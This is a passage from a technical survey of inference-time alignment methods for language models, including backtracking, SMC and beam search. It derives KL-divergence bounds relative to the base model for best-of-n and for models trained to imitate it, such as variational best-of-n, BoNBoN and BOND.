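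Backtracking keeps intermediate errors from affecting how often the walk visits each finished response in the long run. Each link in the tree has a weight equal to the base probability of the longer of the two texts it connects, multiplied by that text's score. The walk crosses links in proportion to these weights, so in the long run it visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response has only one link, whose weight is p(y) × exp(λr(y)) if the final score is the true reward. In that case, the finished responses follow the target distribution exactly, however inaccurate the intermediate scores are.

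The errors affect how long the walk takes. Under the factor-of-(1 + ε) assumption, VGB needs about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get close to its long-run distribution. The walk may then be at an unfinished text, and the proof guarantees a finished response only about once in 8(1 + ε)H runs. The total work therefore grows roughly with the cube of the length, though Rohatgi and colleagues say a simple change reduces this to the square. Sampling whole responses until one is accepted also reproduces the target, but it can take exponentially long.

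The assumption that the scorer is accurate on every text is strong. A weaker version requires the ratio of estimated to true value, and its inverse, to average at most 1 + ε over texts from the target. VGB then guarantees that, except for a fraction δ of the target's probability, no response is more than 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times as probable under the target as under VGB. With H = 200 tokens, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 116,000. This coverage guarantee limits how rarely VGB produces typical target responses, but it doesn't limit KL(q‖p).

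A scorer that is accurate on the base model's own texts, where scorers usually get their training data, can still be too inaccurate for search. A search moves into texts that the base model rarely writes, and the scorer can be badly wrong there while barely affecting its average error. In a constructed case with 40 binary tokens, the average error over base-model texts is about one in a million, yet every algorithm that relies on those scores can almost always miss a single response that makes up half the target.

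In experiments with trained scorers, VGB stayed closer to the target than step-by-step sampling on the a, b, c task, with a larger advantage for longer responses. On a task of writing Python test cases with Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, VGB matched the target's length distribution better than step-by-step sampling did, but the two were about equal on two other measures. These experiments stopped the walk at the first finished response instead of running it for the required time, which can bias the output.

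### Beam search with exact values of the wrong kind

Beam search can fail even when every score is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which responses are H binary tokens long and all equally likely under the base model. For H = 20, a response has a reward of 1 if it starts with 0 and its last ten tokens are all 0. Any response that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512, and all other responses have a reward of 0.

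The step score is the exact average reward if the base model writes the rest. Throughout the first ten tokens, every text starting with 1 scores 1/512 and every text starting with 0 scores 1/1,024. A beam of up to 512 texts therefore discards every text starting with 0, including all those that could earn a reward of 1. Sampling in proportion to base probability times reward produces a text with a reward of 1 about a third of the time.

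The average reward is the wrong score for beam search because it undervalues a partial text with one excellent but unlikely continuation. If each partial text were scored by the highest reward it could still reach, beam search would find the best response even with a beam width of one.

Beam search also moves further from the base model here. If it breaks ties by a fixed rule, it always returns the same response, so its divergence from the base model is that response's surprisal, 13.9 nats, compared with 2.4 nats for the proportional sampler. Beam search still discards the best responses when it uses soft values. In a second example, with rewards of 1, ½ and 0, it gets a reward of ½, while the tilted distribution averages about ⅔.

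### Normalising at each step or once

Errors can accumulate even without a trained scorer. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again. Doing this after every token is called local normalisation. Global normalisation discards the same responses but divides only once, by the total probability of the remaining responses.

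Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, each of the next 100 tokens is certain. After B, the most likely token at each of the next 100 steps has probability 0.9, and the sampler discards the alternatives. Local normalisation leaves A and B equally likely, but with global normalisation the sampler almost always chooses A, because the one remaining response that starts with B has a base probability of only 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000013.

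The locally normalised output is 4.57 nats from the globally normalised one, and the gap grows by 0.053 nats with each further token. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* that the divergence in either direction can grow linearly with the maximum length. They also prove that it is at most T × log(1/p_min), where T is the maximum length and p_min is the smallest share of probability that the sampler keeps at any step. For 512 tokens, the limit is 54 nats when the sampler keeps 90% of the probability. When it keeps the 50 most likely of 50,432 tokens, the guaranteed share is much smaller and the limit exceeds 3,500 nats.

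In this setting, distance from the target converts exactly into distance from the base model. If w is the total base probability of the permitted responses, any distribution restricted to them satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) + log(1/w)

where q* is the globally normalised distribution. In the example, this gives 4.57 + 0.69 = 5.27 nats after rounding. Global normalisation therefore has the lowest possible divergence among all samplers that respect the restriction.

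Global normalisation doesn't necessarily produce better text than local normalisation. Gareev and colleagues compared the two on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most settings, global normalisation scored worse on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text, and its output was shorter and more repetitive. The researchers could sample the global distribution only approximately, by repeatedly proposing locally normalised responses and accepting or rejecting them.

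Rohatgi and colleagues found the opposite when the task was to write a sentence without the letter "e". A language-model judge rated sentences from VGB, which corrects for local normalisation, as more coherent than those from local normalisation. The results probably differ because discarding unlikely tokens always leaves the model an ordinary continuation, whereas avoiding a letter can leave it partway through a phrase with no natural ending.

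### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps several partial responses, as beam search does, but chooses the survivors at random. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues guide it with learned scores (*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2024). At each step, SMC extends each of K partial responses by one token and gives each a weight. If the base model proposes the tokens, the weight is the response's new score divided by its score one token earlier. SMC then draws K survivors with replacement, with probability proportional to weight, so responses with high weights may appear several times and others may be dropped.

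At the last token, SMC computes the weights with the true reward instead of an estimate, then returns one response with probability proportional to its final weight. As K grows, the output distribution approaches the target even if the intermediate scores are inaccurate, but less accurate scores increase the number of partial responses needed to get close to it.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) finds that a search can need far fewer partial responses if it uses the scores as well as the base model to propose tokens. A single partial response is enough if each score is close enough to the average over its continuations. However, the search must score many possible tokens before it proposes one.

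*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which SMC with a finite number of partial responses provably comes close to its target. In the paper's experiments, these conditions predicted the sampling error well but not necessarily the accuracy of the final answers.

The probability that SMC returns a given response is intractable to compute, because it depends on every possible set of K partial responses. The counting bound still applies when the base model proposes the tokens. If the log weights at each step differ by at most Δ, that step multiplies the expected number of copies of a text by at most K/(1 + (K − 1) × exp(−Δ)), the same factor as in soft best-of-k.

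### Bounds from above and below

Zhao and colleagues measure the distance to the target, q*, using its normalising constant, Z, which is the average of exp(λr) over the base model's responses. Multiplying the average weights from each step of an SMC run gives an unbiased estimate of Z, called Ẑ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z, and the difference between them is an upper bound on KL(q‖q*), where q is the distribution of the returned response.

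If an exact sample from the target is available, the procedure can be run with that sample among the K partial responses, keeping at least one copy of it in each round and treating the other places as usual. The average of log Ẑ over these runs is at least log Z, and the amount by which it exceeds log Z is an upper bound on KL(q*‖q). The difference between this average and the one from ordinary runs is an upper bound on the sum of both divergences, and it can be computed without knowing Z.

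In the soft best-of-k example, the two equally likely answers have weights 1 and 3. For one round with K = 4, log Z is 0.693.

| Quantity | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Average log Ẑ, ordinary run | 0.659 |
| Average log Ẑ, with a planted target sample | 0.725 |
| Limit on KL(q‖q*) | 0.034 |
| True KL(q‖q*) | 0.008 |
| Limit on KL(q*‖q) | 0.032 |
| True KL(q*‖q) | 0.008 |

The planted sample matters most when the search misses a response that makes up much of the target. Suppose one response has a base probability of one in a million and a weight of ten million, while every other response has a weight of 1. The rare response makes up 91% of the target, and log Z is 2.4. With K = 100, only one ordinary run in 10,000 finds it, so log Ẑ is almost always zero and looks stable. Planting a target sample raises the average log Ẑ to 10.5, which shows that ordinary runs are missing the response.

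Exact samples are sometimes easy to obtain. If the target is reviews with a particular star rating, one can sample a review from the base model and then draw a rating from the classifier's probabilities. The review is an exact sample from the target for that rating. For other targets, rejection sampling works if the highest possible weight is known and acceptances aren't too rare.

### From the target to the base model

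A small distance from the target doesn't by itself give a distance from the base model. The two are related by

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) + E_q[log(q*(y)/p(y))]

The last term averages over the search's outputs, so KL(q*‖p), which averages over the target's, is not a valid substitute. The term is always at most the largest value of log(q*(y)/p(y)), which for a tilted target is at most λ times the range of the reward. If λ = 5 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a sampler within 0.1 nats of the target is therefore at most 5.1 nats from the base model, whatever the output's length.

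SMC allows a more precise calculation. For a tilted target, log(q*(y)/p(y)) is λr(y) − log Z. The limit on KL(q‖q*) is log Z minus the average of log Ẑ. Adding the two cancels the unknown log Z:

KL(q‖p) ≤ λE_q[r] − E[log Ẑ]

Both terms come from ordinary runs, without a sample from the target. In the two-answer example, the bound is 0.103 nats and the true divergence is 0.077. For a single round, the bound equals the earlier one, log k minus the entropy of the selection probabilities. In the rare-response example, the bound is below 0.001 nats, which correctly shows that the output is still very close to the base model, even though it is far from the target.

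Some guarantees use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but a small distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. With a distance of 0.01, 1% of outputs can be anything. If those outputs have a surprisal of 300 nats under the base model, they can add about 3 nats to the divergence from it. An event with a base probability of one in a million could also happen 1% of the time.

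Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a guarantee of this kind for rejection sampling at each step. Their sampler draws a continuation from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(Ŵ − b), where b is a learned baseline that depends on the text so far. A lower baseline means fewer rejections, but every continuation that scores above it is accepted with probability 1, however high its score, which distorts the output. The guarantee therefore includes a coverage condition, which requires that from any text, the chance of drawing a continuation above the baseline stays below a constant, such as one half.

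The errors from the baselines add up over the steps. Inaccurate soft values add a separate error, which is at most

½ × exp(2B) × √(sum over steps of the mean squared error)

when λ times the reward lies between −B and B. With λ = 5 and a reward range of 1, B is 2.5. Keeping this error below 0.1 over 200 steps then requires a typical error in the soft values of less than about 0.0001. At λ = 1, an error of 0.005 is enough. The mean squared error here is an average over base-model texts, which Rohatgi and colleagues show is insufficient in general. The two results are compatible because exp(2B) becomes enormous in their counterexamples.

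The number of rejections also limits the distance from the base model, however inaccurate the scores are. If a sampler accepts a fraction a of the continuations it draws after a given text, it makes no continuation more than 1/a times as probable as it is under the base model, and it needs 1/a draws on average. The KL divergence of a response is therefore at most the sum, over its steps, of the log of the average number of draws. A search that averages 1.1 draws at each of 200 steps is at most about 19 nats from the base model.

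## Models trained to imitate best-of-n

A model trained to imitate a search provides the probability of its output, which the search itself doesn't, so sampling from the trained model is enough to measure that model's KL divergence from the base model. The trained model also takes less compute to run than best-of-n because it generates one sample per response instead of n.

However, this divergence is measured on the trained model, and best-of-n itself may diverge from the base model by a different amount. The relationship between the two divergences depends on the training loss. Below, q is the best-of-n distribution over whole responses and π is the trained model's distribution.

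### Variational best-of-n

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) trains a model π to minimise KL(π‖q), where q is the best-of-n distribution. This is possible because q has an exact formula, q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that a base sample scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. The researchers estimate F⁻ by scoring a few hundred base samples for each prompt. A statistical test found no difference between estimates from 250 and 600 samples on any of 5,000 prompts.

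Since F(y) = F⁻(y) + p(y), expanding F(y)ⁿ and subtracting F⁻(y)ⁿ leaves a sum of positive terms. One of them is n × p(y) × F⁻(y)^(n−1), so q(y) is at least p(y) × F⁻(y)^(n−1). Taking logarithms and averaging over the trained model's outputs gives

−KL(π‖q) ≥ (n − 1) × E_π[log F⁻(y)] − KL(π‖p)

The right-hand side has the form of the usual reinforcement-learning objective, an average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Here the reward is the logarithm of a response's percentile, and n sets its weight. At n = 1 only the penalty remains, so the best choice is the base model.

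The reward depends only on rank, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward by 0.69, while moving it from the 98th to the 99th raises it by 0.01. Training therefore does more to eliminate bad responses than to find excellent ones. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) derive nearly the same reward and conjecture that these properties make flaws in the scorer harder to exploit.

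The simplified objective fails when individual responses have high probability. In the two-answer example, where the model outputs "yes" 90% of the time, no answer scores below "yes" if the scorer rates "no" higher. F⁻ is then zero for "yes", and the objective is minus infinity for any model that ever outputs "yes". The exact formula for q(y) avoids this. The difference seems small for longer text, since Amini and colleagues found that the two objectives gave very similar results on film reviews.

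In that experiment, they trained a GPT-2 model to write positive reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. They varied n from 1 to 512 and compared the results with PPO, DPO and BoNBoN, another method of imitating best-of-n. The table shows each method's share of the Pareto frontier, the set of trained models that no other trained model beats on both reward and divergence.

| Training method | Share of frontier, by win rate | Share of frontier, by average reward |
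|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-n itself did better than all four, even with its divergence plotted as the upper bound S(n). The shares don't show the size of the divergences, which the paper gives only in plots.

The second experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. Best-of-n again had the highest win rate and reward. The comparison with PPO may not have used equal penalty strengths, because the paper describes n = 100 as equivalent to a PPO penalty weight of 0.05, but its own conversion, n = 1 + 1/weight, gives n = 21. S(n) is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 2.1 nats for n = 21.

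### The log n certificate

Minimising KL(π‖q) also limits how far the trained model can move from the base model. Splitting the log ratio at q gives

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖q) + E_π[log(q(y)/p(y))]

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as probable, so the last term is at most log n, whichever responses the average covers. Therefore

KL(π‖p) ≤ KL(π‖q) + log n

The first term on the right is the training gap. If it is 0.1 nats and n is 8, the trained model is at most 2.18 nats from the base model, whatever the length of its responses.

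Suppose a model trained to imitate best-of-four in the two-answer example outputs "no" half the time, while the search outputs it 34% of the time. The training gap is 0.051 nats, and the certificate is 1.44 nats. The trained model's true divergence from the base model is 0.511 nats.

The certificate uses log n instead of S(n) because the trained model may favour the responses that best-of-n amplifies most. A small training gap limits how much it can do so. By a standard inequality (the Donsker–Varadhan formula), the average of any quantity under π is at most the training gap plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under q. Applying this to log(q/p) gives

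KL(π‖p) ≤ 2 × KL(π‖q) + log[n²/(2n − 1)]

The last term is the order-2 Rényi divergence bound for best-of-n. For the two-answer model, the whole limit is 0.93 nats. For n = 100 and a gap of 0.1, it is 4.12 nats, compared with 4.71 from the simpler certificate.

Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can measure KL(π‖p) directly and doesn't need either limit. The limits are useful for showing in advance that this kind of training can't take the model far from its starting point unless the imitation is poor. They require an accurate estimate of the gap. The logarithm of an estimated percentile is too low on average, so the gap looks larger than it is, which is an error in the safe direction.

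### Training on the winning responses

A simpler approach is to run best-of-n many times and fine-tune the base model to give the winning outputs high probability. This minimises KL(q‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction, and does not bound KL(π‖p).

Suppose a model samples from the best-of-four distribution 99% of the time and otherwise writes one long, garbled response with a surprisal of 1,000 nats under the base model. Best-of-four almost never produces that response, so it barely affects the fine-tuning loss, and KL(q‖π) is only 0.01 nats. But the model diverges from the base model by about 10.6 nats, compared with at most 0.64 for best-of-four. The problem would show up in the loss of variational best-of-n, because KL(π‖q) is at least 9.9 nats.

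Experimental results differ. Amini and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on best-of-n winners moved too far from the base model for the reward they gained. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* reports only a marginal improvement over the base model and attributes the small gain to inefficient use of data. Either outcome is possible even when the fine-tuning loss is low.

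Fine-tuning on the winners does provide something else, a lower bound on the divergence of the search:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖π) + E_q[log(π(y)/p(y))] ≥ E_q[log(π(y)/p(y))]

The average is over responses from the search, and the ratio uses only the known probabilities of two models. Running the search is therefore enough to estimate the right-hand side. The inequality holds for any model π, and the bound is tighter when π imitates the search more closely.

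For the model that outputs "no" half the time, the bound is 0.168 nats, the search's true divergence is 0.217, and the model's own divergence is 0.511. Measuring the imitator on its own outputs can therefore overestimate the search's divergence, while scoring the search's outputs with the imitator gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The scored responses must not be in the imitator's training data, since memorisation would inflate their probabilities.

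### The losses of BoNBoN and BOND

BoNBoN adds a comparison between the best and worst of the n candidates to fine-tuning on the winners. For each pair, it calculates how much training has raised the log-probability of the best response relative to the worst. It then penalises the squared difference between this number and a target:

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

The target is the average for best-of-n when scores are continuous. With eight candidates, it is 18.1 nats, compared with 1.2 for S(8). Nearly all of the target comes from making the worst response less likely.

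This comparison doesn't limit the divergence from the base model. Halving the probability of both responses leaves the comparison unchanged, and the lost probability can move to any other response. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* reports that models trained on the comparison alone tended to shift probability to very long responses. The fine-tuning term counteracts this by keeping the winners probable, but it measures KL(q‖π), so the combined loss doesn't guarantee the log n bound on divergence from the base model.

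The paper also treats best-of-n as minimising both parts, which doesn't seem right for the comparison. With two candidates and continuous scores, the target is 1, and best-of-two's average squared difference from it is 1. A tilted distribution with weights exp(2v), where v is a response's percentile, reduces this to 1/3, the lowest possible value. That distribution is 0.152 nats from the base model, compared with 0.193 nats for best-of-two. The error is small here, but even perfect training on the comparison would not reproduce best-of-n.

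In experiments with Pythia-2.8B on dialogue and summaries, BoNBoN came closer than the other trained models to best-of-n's combination of win rate and divergence. The paper plots the estimated divergences beside the theoretical curve but does not list their values. DPO and a related method, IPO, could match BoNBoN's win rates only with much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of responses. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length well.

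A model's win rate against the base model is enough to set a lower limit on its KL divergence from that model. The paper derives the highest win rate possible at each KL divergence, so a model preferred to the base model 85% of the time must be at least 0.90 nats away. Best-of-n formulas extended to fractional n give 0.91 nats at that win rate. The paper prints sample replies from BoNBoN, DPO and IPO models that all win about 85% of the time. The same minimum applies to all three, even though their replies differ greatly in style and length.

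BOND minimises a weighted average of KL(π‖q) and KL(q‖π), known as the Jeffreys divergence. With equal weights, KL(π‖q) is at most twice the loss, so

KL(π‖p) ≤ 2 × loss + log n

Including the second divergence therefore weakens the certificate without removing it. It also discourages the model from concentrating on a few good responses, which KL(π‖q) penalises only lightly. Sessa and colleagues tested the loss on news summaries with n = 4, 8 and 16. Weighting the two divergences from best-of-n equally kept both low, whereas minimising only one left the other higher. Training on KL(q‖π) alone also produced lower-ranked summaries.

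They also measured the divergence from the base model but did not compare it with S(n), so the published figures don't show how closely any of these trained models matches the divergence of exact best-of-n.

### Repeated rounds of selection

BOND can also work in rounds. The model first learns to imitate best-of-two from the base model, then best-of-two from the resulting model, and so on. Each round needs only two candidates, but the effect compounds over the rounds.

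If every round uses the same score, two rounds of best-of-two are equivalent to best-of-four. Each candidate in the second round is the better of two base samples, so the winner is the best of four. Sessa and colleagues note that, in general, M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᴹ.

The bound for two rounds is S(4), or 0.636 nats. Adding S(2) for each round gives 0.386 nats, which is too low, and adding log 2 for each round gives 1.386 nats, which is too high.

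| Rounds of best-of-two | Equivalent single choice | Correct bound (nats) | Sum of S(2) (nats) | Sum of log 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 2 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 2 | best of 4 | 0.636 | 0.386 | 1.386 |
| 3 | best of 8 | 1.204 | 0.579 | 2.079 |
| 5 | best of 32 | 2.497 | 0.966 | 3.466 |
| 10 | best of 1,024 | 5.932 | 1.931 | 6.931 |

The sum of log 2 is the correct limit on the log density ratio, and it exceeds the KL bound by less than one nat for any number of rounds. The sum of S(2) falls further below the KL bound with each round, and it is well below the true divergence when single responses are improbable.

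Adding S(2) for the two rounds gives too low a total, for the same reason that adding a blockwise bound to a fine-tuned model's divergence does. At percentile v, the first round multiplies the density by 2v. The logarithm of this factor averages 0.193 over the first round's outputs but 0.443 over the final outputs. Adding the second round's 0.193 to 0.443 gives the total divergence from the base model, 0.636.

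S(k) can be added over the steps of a search, but not over successive rounds of training. The chain rule allows addition over the steps within a response because each step chooses a new piece of text. Once the search has committed to an opening, later choices don't change how often that opening appears, so the opening's divergence stays the same. A second round of training chooses again among complete responses, which changes the frequency of everything the first round selected.

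If the rounds use different scores, their effects can also partly cancel. For example, if scores are continuous and the second round prefers the responses that the first round ranked lowest, the final divergence is 0.136 nats, less than after the first round alone. S(4) remains an upper bound for any two scores, because the procedure still returns one of four independent base samples.

Training adds errors that later rounds can amplify. If an early model produces an odd kind of response 1% of the time and it scores higher than other responses, four further rounds of exact best-of-two can raise that to 15%. So the final model may not be close to exact repeated selection, even if the training gap in each round is small. Measuring the final model directly against the original base model avoids this problem because it doesn't involve summing over rounds.

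Sessa and colleagues use this direct measurement for J-BOND, their practical version of the method. J-BOND replaces separate rounds with a reference model that gradually moves toward the model in training. In their experiment with Gemma 7B, the KL divergence from the base model rose roughly linearly. One would expect this pattern from repeated best-of-two, where each round after the first few adds nearly log 2 to the bound. At the same divergence, J-BOND also achieved higher reward than reinforcement learning with any of four penalty weights.

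J-BOND only approximates best-of-two at each stage, because it estimates a response's percentile from two samples. A response scores −log 16 if it is worse than both samples, and zero otherwise. With continuous scores, the ideal result of training on this reward alone would be 0.209 nats from the reference model, slightly more than the 0.193 for best-of-two.

### Imitating a step-by-step search

Variational best-of-n, BoNBoN and BOND all train models to imitate selection among whole responses. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* comes closest to testing step-by-step search. A model trained to imitate RMOD, the paper's decoding method, had a measured divergence of 8.48 nats, while the additive bound on RMOD's own divergence was 27.73 nats.

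Since the model was trained on RMOD's responses, 8.48 nats is neither an upper nor a lower bound on RMOD's own divergence. A lower bound would require running RMOD on new prompts and averaging log π(y) − log p(y) over its responses. If that average were 15 nats, for example, RMOD's divergence would lie between 15 and 27.73 nats, and the additive bound would be too high by a factor of at most 1.8.

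The log n bound extends to a model that imitates the selection at each block separately. Its divergence from the base model is, by the chain rule, at most the sum of the training gaps plus log k for each block it writes. With sixteen blocks and sixteen candidates per block, the log k terms alone add up to 44 nats, so measuring the divergence directly would normally be more informative.
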